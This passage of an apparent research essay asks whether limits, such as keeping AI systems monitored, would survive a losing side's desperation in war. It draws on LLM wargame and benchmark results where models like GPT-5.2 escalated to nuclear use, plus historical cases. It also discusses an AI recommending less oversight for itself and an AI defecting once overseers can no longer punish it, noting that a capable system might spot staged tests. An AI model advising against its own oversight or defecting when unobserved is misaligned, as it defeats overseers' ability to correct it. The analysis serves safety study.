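Payne ran each crisis scenario either with a deadline or without one. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so any effect of the deadlines cannot be separated from the effects of those differences, a problem known as confounding. The next table shows the stakes in each prompt and how far GPT-5.2 escalated.

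| Scenario | Turn limit | What the prompt put at stake | GPT-5.2's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 40 | Credibility with allies | 125–250 |
| Power transition | 40 | Global standing | 175–450 |
| Resource race | 15 | An entire mineral concession | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 | A vital territory | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 | The government's survival and its leaders' lives | 725–1000 |
| First strike | 15 | National annihilation | 950–1000 |

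The two scenarios with the highest peaks also carried the worst potential losses, and their prompts encouraged escalation. The regime survival prompt included the instruction that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to the threat of ruin, to the instruction or to the deadline.

The resource race is the most helpful comparison. Its prompt threatened serious economic and technological decline, far short of annihilation, yet GPT-5.2 escalated further than in any scenario without a deadline. This suggests that the deadline itself had some effect, though the winner-take-all rule could also have contributed. Payne argues that GPT-5.2 behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadlines as the cause. Payne also mentions rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 stayed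 restrained. These would be stronger evidence, but the list of games without deadlines does not include this scenario.

Combining a last round with the threat of ruin is less of a problem for the argument about caps than it would be in a study of deadlines alone, because a losing side in a real war often faces both together. But the two call for different remedies. A mediator could address the last round by keeping a ceasefire's end date uncertain, while addressing the threat of ruin would require better surrender terms.

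Two games that ran the full 40 turns hint that a last round matters most to a side that is losing badly. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, one side slowly lost a little ground. Neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, even on the last turn. In another game, Claude described its position against GPT-5.2 as catastrophic. On turn 40 it signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward, but it threatened the enemy's cities instead. Claude made such threats in most of its games, so it might have made this one even without a last round.

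### Why no model made a concession

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one, in any of the 21 games. The models de-escalated only by becoming less violent, and the mildest action any of them took was to return to their starting positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of their choices).

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models may believe any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of the game are another possible explanation. Territory goes to the side with the more escalatory action, so a concession loses ground and brings nothing in return. In a real war, a losing leader might concede a province in exchange for amnesty or an army's safe retreat, but the simulation had no such deals. It is therefore weak evidence that a model would reject generous surrender terms, which in the earlier example could persuade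 a losing faction to keep the cap.

The game also ended with the war, so neither side had to live with the consequences of a nuclear strike or face courts and angry neutral states. In theory, the threat of postwar punishment could sustain restraint. Without it, the last turn in the simulation was more final than the last month of most wars would be.

Threats did not work well in the simulation. The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and their enemies de-escalated on the next turn only 27% of the time. A cap also depends on threats, but Payne's figure does not show how often enemies would have de-escalated without a threat.

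### A larger test of nuclear advice

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on many more questions, under much less pressure. They wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy and varied which country the model was advising. They asked each version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 responses in total. In 76 of the scenarios, the model chose how far to escalate a crisis, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

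Each of the eight models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 was one of the eight, so its answers help check Payne's results. When the researchers added sentences saying the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4.2 percentage points more often. DeepSeek had the largest increase, at 8.3 points, and five of the eight models showed no significant change.

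This effect is small compared with the change in GPT-5.2's behavior in the crisis games. One possible explanation is that a model in the benchmark answered a single question, with no deadline and no earlier defeats. The added sentences also combined the threat to survival with a suggestion to use nuclear weapons, so the threat may not have caused even this modest increase. The two studies suggest that telling a model its country is in mortal danger is not enough to make it reckless, but that losing over many turns with no time left might be.

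In the benchmark, models also often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's models usually met only once in a given scenario, so some of the differences between games may be due to chance.

Models that cooperated in one kind of test did not always cooperate in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's games, one of the highest rates, but in the benchmark it refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. One reason may be that the benchmark allowed only a yes or a no. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a few arms control questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24 and proposed conditional cooperation each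 time. A cap on concessions is a form of conditional cooperation, so the yes-or-no answers may understate the models' support for such a cap.

### Advisers to a losing side

The experiments suggest that a language model's past advice would be a poor guide to what it would tell a government that is losing a war. An official who had seen GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have considered it cautious, perhaps too cautious, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Payne therefore recommends testing models under different time limits as well as in different scenarios.

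The leader also chooses how to word the question. In Guo's experiment, replacing the words "fairness concern" with "selfishness" in one player's instructions ended much of the cooperation between two copies of GPT-4. A leader who wants to gamble could describe the war as hopeless and tell the model to consider everything. If the answer is still unwelcome, the leader can ask again, and would often get the desired one. For 21% of the benchmark's escalation prompts, GPT-5.2 gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations over five runs.

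The winning side's adviser can make things worse by failing to predict the losing side's gamble. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 launched tactical nuclear strikes. A winning government with such an adviser might see no need to offer the losing side better terms.

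None of these experiments tested the most awkward case, in which an AI adviser would benefit from its own advice. A losing government might ask an AI system whether to loosen the government's oversight of that system. If the system recommended more computing power and less monitoring for itself, the government would have little time to judge whether this was sound military advice. The experiments show only that some models can favour drastic measures when time is short, even if they have nothing to gain.

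### An AI system with its own last round

The ten-round games are more directly relevant to an AI system that is a party to a deal. Suppose a state gives the system more freedom in return for a promise to behave well. The system has a reason to keep its promise as long as people can punish it by taking that freedom away. Its last round comes when they can no longer do so, and each further grant of freedom brings it closer.

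Before the last round, a system that keeps its promises for their own sake can look just like one that keeps them only to avoid punishment. In round nine, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 55.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 54.1%. In round ten, Claude cooperated 56.9% of the time and Gemini never did. If a state thought its AI system was equally likely to behave like either model, seeing it cooperate in round nine would raise the chance that it resembles Claude from 50% to only about 51%. Seeing it cooperate in round ten would show that it resembles Claude, but by then a real state would no longer be able to respond.

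Overseers could try to stage a false last round, in which the system wrongly believes that nobody can correct it. However, a capable system might recognise the test and behave well for that reason.

In these games, some models change their behaviour exactly when the threat of punishment is gone, so long cooperation is weak evidence about what a system will do after that point. The games do not establish that Gemini 3 Pro would betray people or that Claude Opus 4.6 would not. A model that defects in the last round of a game about points may only be doing what it interprets the game as requiring.

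### What small payments and imaginary defeats leave out

People in economics experiments risk, at worst, going home with less money. In the earlier example, the losing faction broke the cap because defeat was nearly as bad for it as an AI catastrophe. No player was in that position in the experiments on people described here, because both players started out equal and could earn the same amounts. Researchers could come a little closer by paying a prize only to players who reach a target score, which would tempt those far behind to take risks near the end, though missing a prize would still be much less serious than prison or execution.

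A language model playing a leader who faces execution is not itself in danger. Its output depends on what it learned from human texts about war and on how the researcher describes the crisis. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of Payne's simulated games, while no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne points out that the historical record may be misleading too, since it contains no case of a great power under this much pressure. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results can't directly show whether the models escalate more than people would. In a wargame about the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

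Real danger could change a leader's behaviour in either direction. A leader who expects to die after a defeat has more reason to gamble than anyone in a laboratory, but fear can also hold people back. Payne thinks intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and suggests that models may use nuclear weapons more readily because they lack it. A leader who feared an untrusted AI system might keep the cap where a model playing that leader would break it.

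## Statistical studies of restraint in war

Political scientists have compiled data on how states and leaders behaved in wars where they faced conquest or execution. The data cover limits that protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded, or that forbid certain weapons, so they are relevant to a cap on concessions only by analogy.

Three claims about desperate states are easy to confuse: that states break limits when they are losing, that they break them in long wars with heavy casualties, and that they break them when they expect a final round. A state can lose without fighting a long war, as the Netherlands did when Germany defeated it in five days in May 1940. An army can suffer terrible casualties in the trenches while slowly winning. Two states waiting for a ceasefire to take effect face a final round even if the war was short and neither is ahead. Evidence for one claim may therefore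 have little bearing on the others.

### Costly wars and attacks on civilians

*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes, 2006) analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 to find when governments adopt a policy of harming civilians. Two conditions mattered, even when Downes considered several factors together. One was a war of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down, and the government hopes that attacking civilians will limit its own losses and make the enemy give up. The other was a plan to annex territory, where the attacker wants to remove people who might later rebel.

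Downes's *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) adds that governments are more likely to treat civilians as legitimate targets when their military fortunes worsen. This is weaker support for the claim about losing sides than it may seem, because "desperation" in the book covers both a state's wish to avert defeat and its wish to reduce its own military casualties. A state that is sure of victory can have the second motive. Data on attrition are therefore a much better test of whether costly wars break limits than of whether losing does.

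In *Restraint or Propellant?* (2007), a study of wars between states from 1900 to 2003, Downes found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 civilians. Democracies also killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars.

Desperation is hard to measure without circular reasoning. If a researcher decides that a government must have been desperate because it bombed cities, its desperation cannot explain the bombing. Classifying wars by attrition avoids the worst of this problem, since researchers can identify trench warfare without looking at how civilians were treated. But a siege or blockade starves civilians and also helps make a war one of attrition, so the measure can still confuse cause and effect. Death counts are also uncertain. Historians do not know the civilian losses of the First World War even to the nearest million, according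 to *Victims of War*, the Wilson Quarterly's review of Downes's book.

Weak armies may also harm civilians without any decision by the government. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that a lack of military capacity makes soldiers more desperate and weakens the state's control over them. Without any leader choosing to gamble, a losing army might likewise stop monitoring its AI systems because it has run out of trained staff.

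### Do losing sides break more rules?

James Morrow's data on the laws of war allow a more direct test. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, explains compliance mainly by reciprocity, the threat that a victim will respond in kind. A later book draft, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009), describes the data in detail. They cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's treatment of one enemy on one issue, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. The main analysis covers eight issues, including chemical and biological weapons, aerial bombing, prisoners and civilians.

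Morrow scored how serious and frequent the violations were, then sorted the cases into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases coded from evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% none.

A companion chapter gives the full estimates for 1,066 cases. Morrow held constant the enemy's conduct, treaty ratification, democracy, relative power, the issue, who started the war, and battle deaths relative to population. The table below, calculated from these estimates, shows how much each change adds to an underlying violation score. An increase of roughly 1.2 to 1.6 in this score lowers compliance by one level.

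| Change | Added to the violation score |
|---|---|
| Losing the war, with a quarter of the two sides' combined power | 0.41 |
| Losing the war, with half of it | 0.22 |
| Losing the war, with three quarters of it | 0.02 |
| Starting the war | 0.32 |
| 14 more battle deaths per 1,000 people (one standard deviation) | 0.34 |
| A rule on civilians instead of one on chemical and biological weapons | 1.58 |

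Losers broke more rules, and weak losers broke more than strong ones, as the argument about desperation predicts, but the effect is modest. For a side as strong as its enemy, losing mattered less than a large increase in battle deaths, and far less than the kind of rule at stake.

The variable also records which states eventually lost, and these may not be the states that expected to lose at the time. Morrow dates Germany's first violation against Soviet prisoners to 22 June 1941, the day Germany invaded. Germany eventually lost that war, but it was hardly desperate when it invaded. Some of the link between losing and misconduct may therefore come from confident states that broke the rules early and lost later.

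The result for battle deaths supports the claim about costly wars, but a similar caution applies because breaking rules can itself make a war deadlier, as when poison gas kills soldiers.

### Retaliation in real wars

The case for a cap depends on threats of retaliation, and Morrow's data suggest that such threats are real. In 580 of the 1,066 cases, both enemies were at the same level of compliance, and in only 76 were they more than one level apart. Because enemies might behave alike just from fighting the same war, Morrow also ran a test using only the part of the enemy's conduct that could be predicted from other facts, such as its political system. He still found that each side responded to the other's violations with its own. The response was about twice as strong when both states had ratified the relevant treaty.

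The other side's violations also came quickly. After one side's first violation, the estimated chance that the other would commit one the next day was over 40%, and within five days it was about five in six. The dates do not show that revenge was the motive, or that the second violation was as serious as the first. Even so, a state that breaks a visible cap is unlikely to keep the advantage to itself for long.

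Ratification alone had less effect. Democracies complied more when they had ratified a treaty, but other states' behaviour hardly changed unless the enemy had ratified it too. Beth Simmons, who studies treaty compliance, warns that comparing states that ratified with those that didn't may understate what treaties achieve, because states outside a treaty can also adopt its norms. Enemies may also learn less from ratification now than they once did. Chilton notes in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's finished book, that 196 countries have joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. If every government signed a cap, the signatures would reveal little about which governments intended to comply.

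Compliance depended most on the kind of rule. States kept to the rules on chemical and biological weapons best, and to those on civilians worst. Morrow attributes this to who can break each rule. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can shoot a civilian, and the enemy then has to guess whether the government ordered it. A ban on letting AI systems fire weapons might work more like the rules on gas, because the authority to fire would probably come from the top. A rule on monitoring those systems is more like the rules on civilians, since any tired unit could skip its checks.

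### When limits first break

Morrow found that first violations tend to come early in wars, whereas many should come late if desperation were the main cause. The daily risk of a first violation fell by more than a third in the first ten days of a war, and to about an eighth of its initial level within a year. Morrow tried not to date violations too early. When sources gave only the month, for instance, Morrow used its last day.

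Unexpectedly, losing hastened a state's first violation more when the state was strong than when it was weak. By Morrow's estimates, a loser with a quarter of the two sides' combined power took about as long to commit its first violation as a similar state that did not lose. A loser with half the power took about two thirds as long, and one with three quarters took less than half as long. The estimates are imprecise, but they fit the behavior of overconfident attackers better than that of cornered defenders.

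Opportunity explains many early violations. Morrow lists 17 cases in which a state committed frequent major violations early in a war and before its enemy did, although the statistical model predicted restraint. In 11 of them, the violator would have gained even if its victim had retaliated in kind. Italy, for example, could bomb Ethiopian civilians in 1935 because Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond. Similarly, a state whose AI systems were far better than its enemy's might see no reason to accept a cap.

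States close to victory have their own reason to break limits. Morrow treats war as a series of battles and compares the value of winning the next one with the value of losing it. For illustration, suppose ten steps separate total defeat from total victory, and each battle moves the war one step either way with equal probability. Victory is worth 100, defeat is worth 0, and each battle subtracts 1.

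| A side's position | Value of winning the next battle instead of losing it |
|---|---|
| One step from victory | 36 |
| Halfway | 20 |
| One step from defeat | 4 |

If breaking a limit raises the chance of winning the next battle by ten percentage points, it is worth 3.6 to the side close to victory but only 0.4 to the side close to defeat, which would still have to fight many damaging battles to recover. The side close to victory also has less to fear from retaliation, since the war may end before its enemy can respond.

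A ruinous defeat can reverse this. If the losing side values defeat at −200, perhaps because its leaders expect execution, winning the next battle is worth 44 to it, more than the 36 it is worth to the winning side. The two sides are equally tempted when the losing side values defeat at −160. As in the earlier example of a losing faction, which side is more tempted depends on how bad defeat would be.

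It is unclear from the historical record whether the winning or the losing side is more likely to break a limit late in a war. Morrow found only nine cases in which serious violations on an issue began after at least a year of fighting. The violator was ahead in two and behind in two, and neither side had the advantage in the other five. One hypothesis in Morrow's finished book is that late violators tend to be winning. Chilton reports that the book supports its hypotheses, but the nine cases, which come from the draft, do not support this one.

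Opportunity mattered here too. In both cases where the violator was ahead, it had just captured large numbers of enemy soldiers for the first time, so it had previously had little chance to mistreat prisoners. A rule can therefore look stable for years only because nobody has been able to break it.

### Why the data cannot show a last round

None of the nine late violations came within a year of the end of the war. This does not refute the last-round argument, because each date marks only the first violation and is measured from the start of the war. A state that committed a few violations in the second month of a war and abandoned the rule completely in the fortieth would count as an early violator.

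A risk that falls over time can also be misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 states break a rule in the first month whatever happens, while the other 80 face a 1% risk each month until the last, when it jumps to 10%. The overall risk drops from about 21% to 1% after the first month, because the most aggressive states have already broken the rule. Since wars differ in length, the final-month jumps are spread along the whole timeline and are hard to see.

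To test for a last-round effect, a researcher would need to know when each government expected its war to end. Neither Morrow's dates nor Downes's two conditions provide this. Ceasefires with announced start times would offer a good test, because the researcher could compare conduct before and after the announcement. Morrow's 17 unexpected cases include three in which a state with local superiority gained territory by breaking a ceasefire or refusing to enforce one. The last-round argument predicts that states will take land before the lines become fixed, but these states were using their strength rather than trying to escape defeat.

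### Leaders who fear for their jobs

A leader may face a last round before the country does. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, tested whether leaders who are likely to lose office start more international crises, as the theory of gambling for resurrection suggests. They collected data on 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. After dropping cases with missing information, they had 7,776 yearly observations on 1,364 leaders. Because a crisis can also cause a leader to lose office, they estimated both effects together.

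In one statistical study, leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, and a greater risk of crisis made leaders more likely to lose office. Insecure leaders seem to avoid conflicts that could remove them from power.

This is evidence against a broad claim that insecure leaders gamble, but a leader who is losing a war may have no safe choice left, whereas a leader at peace can usually keep the peace. The study measures the loss of office, while Goemans's earlier theory depends on whether a leader also faces exile, prison or death. Because the study covers decisions to start crises, it cannot test whether leaders break limits once they are at war.

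Croco (2015), in *Peace at What Price?*, finds that leaders who share responsibility for taking their country into a war are significantly more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win it. Leaders without that responsibility should find it easier to accept a poor result. Replacing the leader in the middle of a losing war might therefore make a cap on weapons safer, but Croco's evidence covers only the punishment of leaders and the decision to keep fighting.

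### Why some wars become extreme

A small number of wars cause most war deaths. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) sorts two centuries of wars between states by length and by intensity (how quickly deaths accumulate), counting a war as long if it lasts more than a year.

| Kind of war | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Long and intense | 10% | 86% |
| Long, less intense | 18% | 9% |
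| Short and intense | 29% | 3% |
| Short, less intense | 43% | 2% |

Weisiger finds that the longest and deadliest wars tend to come from commitment problems. Often a declining state fights to stop a rival's rise because it expects the rival, once stronger, to demand more, whatever the two agree now. A partial victory doesn't remove that fear, so the declining state sets ambitious aims and accepts heavy losses to achieve them.

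The target of such an attack may conclude that its enemy is aggressive by nature and would break any agreement. It then refuses to negotiate with the enemy's leaders and may demand unconditional surrender. Weisiger contrasts these wars with ones that begin because each side overestimates its chances. Fighting corrects that mistake, faster when it is intense, so wars of this second kind are rarely both long and intense.

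Weisiger's theory explains how long and deadly wars become. It does not directly predict which rules states will break or test the claims about losing sides or a final round. Still, it identifies the wars in which a cap would be hardest to maintain. A state that fears its enemy's future AI systems has a reason to reject a limited peace, and an enemy that demands unconditional surrender cannot also offer the milder terms that might persuade a losing side to observe the cap.

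The statistical evidence is also limited because the wars most like the one in this argument are the rarest, and a few of them supply much of the data. The First World War alone gives 44 possible pairs of enemies before Morrow removes those that did not fight each other or that fought under another state's command. Pairs from the same war share leaders, weapons and alliances, so the 1,066 cases provide much less independent evidence than 1,066 unrelated cases would.

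### Restraint leaves few records

Morrow cannot tell how often the threat of retaliation prevented violations. A massacre may leave witnesses and graves, but there may be no evidence that a government considered breaking a rule and decided against it. Even when records show that both sides complied, they rarely show why. The threat of retaliation may have held them back, or neither may have wanted to break the rule.

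Missing evidence is a related problem. Where Morrow found no information on one side's conduct, the data often use a standard assumption, such as that an army committed occasional serious violations against prisoners. About a quarter of the 1,066 cases rely on such an assumption for at least one side. Without these cases, the link between losing and violations is only slightly weaker, falling from 0.22 to 0.19 for a side as strong as its enemy. But the remaining cases come from better-known wars, which may not be typical.

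A cap on concessions would leave even less evidence of whether it had been kept. If an army secretly stopped reading its AI system's logs and nothing went wrong, later researchers could easily count the army as having kept the cap.

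## Case histories: limits on weapons and targets

Statistics on wars can show when a state broke a limit, but not what its leaders expected to happen next, which letters, minutes and testimony sometimes reveal. The cases below come from the two world wars. Germany broke a limit in 1917 when its leaders thought time was running out, but kept a different one in 1945 when its defeat was certain. Informal truces between the trenches collapsed for reasons unrelated to any approaching end of the war. These cases are famous because they were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how often limits fail.

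### Germany's U-boats in 1917

Under the laws of war at sea, a warship could not attack an unarmed merchant ship without warning. It had to stop the ship, search it and see the crew to safety before sinking it. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) explains that submarine captains found this dangerous because a submarine's only protection was to stay hidden. Once it surfaced, a merchant ship could ram or shell it. Britain added to the danger with Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as merchant ships, which opened fire when a U-boat came close.

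Germany kept to this limit mainly under threat from a neutral country, the United States. German leaders thought Britain's blockade already broke international law, and saw no reason to follow the law alone. But U-boats also killed Americans, and the attacks on the Lusitania, the Arabic and the Sussex each caused a crisis with Washington. Germany often backed down and gave assurances, but later broke them. In 1916 it started an unrestricted campaign and soon abandoned it after American protests, according to the introduction to *Germany's Policy of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare, 31 January 1917* (1917).

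By the end of 1916 Germany was holding its ground, but its enemies had more people, money and materials, and their blockade was cutting off food and fuel. In a memorandum of 22 December, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, argued that the war had to be decided before August 1917, or it would exhaust every country involved, which would be fatal for Germany. He described an all-out U-boat campaign as probably "our last" opportunity (Holtzendorff 1916). Britain and its allies still intended to win, and had announced that Germany must be conquered.

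Holtzendorff based his forecast of a British collapse on arithmetic. He estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, of which perhaps 3 million belonged to neutral countries.

- U-boats would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months.
- Fear would keep at least two fifths of the neutral ships away, which is another 1.2 million tons.
- Britain would therefore lose 4.2 million tons, or 39% of the total.

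Under the existing rules, U-boats would sink about 400,000 tons a month and Britain would lose only 18%, a loss Holtzendorff thought it could survive. A poor harvest in North America made the timing look even better, because Britain would need over 700,000 tons of extra shipping to fetch grain from more distant countries. He promised Britain would ask for peace within five months.

He also wrote that war with the United States was so serious that Germany should do everything possible to avoid it. He accepted it anyway, because he thought American help would arrive too late. He reasoned that the United States could not send large numbers of troops across the Atlantic without ships, and that money could not make up for the shortage. The German merchant ships in American ports would be of little use, since Germany had arranged to have them damaged. Once Britain had given in, he expected the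 United States to support a peace rather than fight on alone.

A threat can fail even when everyone believes it, if the punishment comes too late. With the usual payoffs, a cap needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 if the punishment starts a month after the breach. If the punishment takes a year, the side that breaks the cap collects 5 a month for twelve months, and the discount factor must be at least 0.94. Holtzendorff expected the war to end before the punishment arrived, in which case even perfect patience would not have protected the limit.

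On 8 January 1917 the military leaders agreed to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, and to seek a new chancellor if Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg refused to cooperate. Bethmann did not resist, and the next day, at a meeting in Pless, Germany's leaders formally decided to start on 1 February. They did not expect the United States to stay out. Patterson's *Aftermath* records that Field Marshal Hindenburg said the army was counting on the possibility of war with America, and that Bethmann told a committee of the German parliament on 31 January that he believed America would enter.

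Germany could have pursued peace talks instead. It had encouraged President Woodrow Wilson to offer his help in arranging them, and he renewed the offer on 26 January. By the time the renewed offer reached Berlin, some U-boats had already sailed, and Bethmann heard that it was technically impossible to recall them. A German parliamentary committee, whose 1920 report Gay reprints, doubted that recall was impossible but concluded that the campaign would have gone ahead anyway. Six of its seven members signed the report, and they admitted that the choice looked simpler in hindsight.

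The historian Herwig reports in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* that the U-boats sank an average of 629,862 tons a month in the first four months and 506,069 in the next two, very close to what the navy had promised. But Britain ploughed up grassland, stretched its wheat with other grains and gave food cargoes priority. Four ships a day could carry all the grain it needed. Britain also grouped merchant ships into protected convoys, and only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost.

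The United States declared war on 6 April 1917. Only 225,000 American soldiers had reached France by the end of the year, so Holtzendorff was right that they would arrive slowly. But half a million were at the front by the summer of 1918, and Germany lost the war that autumn. Its prospects in January 1917 had also been better than its leaders knew, because the Russian Empire collapsed within two months of the start of the campaign.

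The case fits the argument about defeat and a last chance quite closely, but desperation was not the only cause. Admiral Tirpitz had threatened a submarine blockade of Britain in an interview in November 1914, a few months into the war, and Holtzendorff had been asking for an unrestricted campaign since at least August 1916. Germany also had 111 U-boats available on the day the campaign began, up from an average of 48 in 1915 and 58 in 1916, although only about 32 could be on patrol at once. Opportunity was part of the explanation, as it was in many of the early violations Morrow describes.

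The people who made the decision also did not see it as a long shot, which a gamble for resurrection usually is. Holtzendorff wrote of "an absolute certainty of success". Bethmann called the U-boats Germany's "last card", but he also rated their chances as good, and Herwig thinks the navy's figures did most to persuade him. Even critics such as Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, argued mainly about those figures. The figures for sinkings proved accurate, but it was a mistake to assume that Britain would not adapt.

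A losing government could make the same mistake about a cap on concessions. It might have a good estimate of how many more targets an AI system could hit without human approval, but a very poor one of how the enemy would respond.

### Germany's unused nerve agents

Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, although both had prepared to. This limit applied only to combat, and Germany murdered people with gas in its concentration camps. German chemists had developed tabun and sarin, nerve agents far deadlier than the gases of the previous war. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, an article for general readers, puts German production at about 12,000 tons, enough to kill millions of people.

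By early 1945 the German leadership faced the conditions under which restraint should be hardest to keep. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler on 18 March that Germany would certainly collapse within four to eight weeks. The Allies were confident of victory and would accept only unconditional surrender, so Hitler could not expect milder terms in return for holding back.

Some people around Hitler wanted to use gas. In testimony of 21 June 1946, published by the Nuremberg Trials Project (1946), Speer named Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and two other senior Nazis, Robert Ley and Martin Bormann. Goebbels also urged Hitler in February 1945 to leave the Geneva Convention. Speer heard from Goebbels's deputy that Hitler had agreed but that resistance from military leaders had stopped the plan. Germany surrendered in May without having used its nerve agents.

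Fear of retaliation is the best-supported explanation for the officers' attitude. According to Speer, they thought gas warfare would be insane because the Allies controlled the air and German cities had no protection. Unlike the American army in 1917, Allied bombers could have punished Germany almost at once, so the threat still deterred them even when the war had only weeks left. In the earlier example, a losing faction kept the cap if it put the chance of a quick and effective response above about 57%, and the officers seem to have put it close to 100%.

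German leaders may also have overestimated what the Allies had. At his trial after the war, Otto Ambros, who had directed a wartime committee on chemical weapons, described a meeting with Hitler on 15 May 1943. In his account, in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, Hitler said Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros replied that he had good reason to think foreign countries knew about it, because scientists had described tabun in 1902 and inventors had patented sarin. He was convinced that if Germany used these gases, other countries could soon copy them and make them in much larger quantities.

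The University of Texas' *The Military Conflict* notes that the Allies had no nerve agents, and Ambros had not claimed that they did. But they had mustard gas and phosgene, and Ambros had told Hitler that some countries could probably make more mustard gas than Germany could. If Hitler came to believe that the Allies had tabun, retaliation would have looked worse to him, but the Allies were just as likely to retaliate without it. Such a mistake could therefore have strengthened the limit without being essential to it. In 1917, by contrast, German leaders underestimated their enemies' response, and that mistake helped to end a limit.

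Germany may also have lacked the means for a large gas campaign. Ambros reported in 1943 that Germany had less than half the amount the general staff wanted of most types of gas. Speer said that three undamaged factories kept working at full speed until November 1944, when he secretly cut off their supply of ingredients despite Hitler's order to continue production. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, said at Nuremberg that Germany did not use gas because the army relied on horses to move its supplies and nobody had a gas mask that would fit a horse. These problems might explain why Germany did not use gas everywhere, but with thousands of tons in stock it could still have used some.

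The evidence on officers' reluctance is mixed. Speer said that no military man supported gas warfare in 1944, but the article on sarin describes senior officers pressing Hitler to use it from early in the war. Both accounts could be true if officers lost their enthusiasm as Germany lost control of the air. In that case, contrary to the argument about desperate states, Germany's worsening prospects made it more restrained because it had become more vulnerable to retaliation.

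Hitler's own reasons are harder to establish. Some historians have traced his reluctance to use gas to being gassed himself in the First World War. Ambros had the impression in 1943 that Hitler did not want to use it, although people around him did. Fear for German cities may have restrained Hitler then, but it is a poor explanation for his restraint in the last weeks of the war, when he gave orders that would have starved their inhabitants.

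Speer and Ambros were both defendants when they testified, and each had an interest in appearing to have prevented a gas war. Speer could partly support the claim about production with Allied evidence that it had stopped by January 1945.

### The demolition order of March 1945

On 19 March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of factories, waterworks, gasworks, and stores of food and clothing throughout the territory Germany still held. Related orders covered bridges, railways, locomotives, and ships. The orders went against the normal practice of leaving a government's own people the means to live after a defeat. A government needs no enemy threat to keep to that limit as long as its leaders care about what comes next.

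If Speer's account is right, Hitler no longer cared whether Germans could survive a defeat. In a letter of 29 March, which Speer read out in court, he reminded Hitler of saying eleven days earlier that if the war was lost, the nation would perish too, and that there was no need to preserve what people would require for even the most basic existence. *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)* (1945), from German History in Documents and Images, similarly concludes that Hitler presented the order as a military necessity but meant it as a punishment for the German people.

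Many of his subordinates expected to live in Germany after the war, and some of them obstructed the order. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), Speer said he had explosives hidden or dropped down mine shafts, and had submachine guns issued to important plants for defense against demolition squads. He persuaded local commanders that the order made no sense, while an official at Nazi Party headquarters held back instructions to evacuate millions of people on foot. Speer had already given food and seed priority over weapons on the railways, so that townspeople could eat once the Allies arrived.

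This was dangerous, because Hitler had recently had officers shot for failing to destroy a bridge and had announced it as a warning to others. But Speer said that by 1945 almost any sensible measure could be carried out against official policy, because reasonable people were glad if someone else took responsibility. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* also describes Hitler's power as so eroded that he had to accept open insubordination.

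Speer said he resisted the destruction because later German governments and generations would have to live with it. He said his decisive reason for opposing nerve agents, ahead of the military one, was that the victors would hold any new international crimes against the German people. As a defendant, he had a motive to say this, but he had made much the same argument about Germany's future in his memorandum of 18 March, before he was on trial.

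The threat of later punishment cannot restrain a leader who expects to die in defeat, but the demolition order shows that such a leader may still depend on people who expect to survive. If a state needs many people to carry out a decision, its restraint may last until most of them have given up hope, even if its leader gave up earlier.

The case does not show that subordinates prevented gas warfare in the same way. Neither Speer nor Ambros described an order from Hitler to use nerve agents, so nobody had to refuse one. They may have made such an order less likely by telling Hitler it would fail, and Speer may have made it harder to carry out by cutting off supplies. Their testimony cannot establish how much either action mattered.

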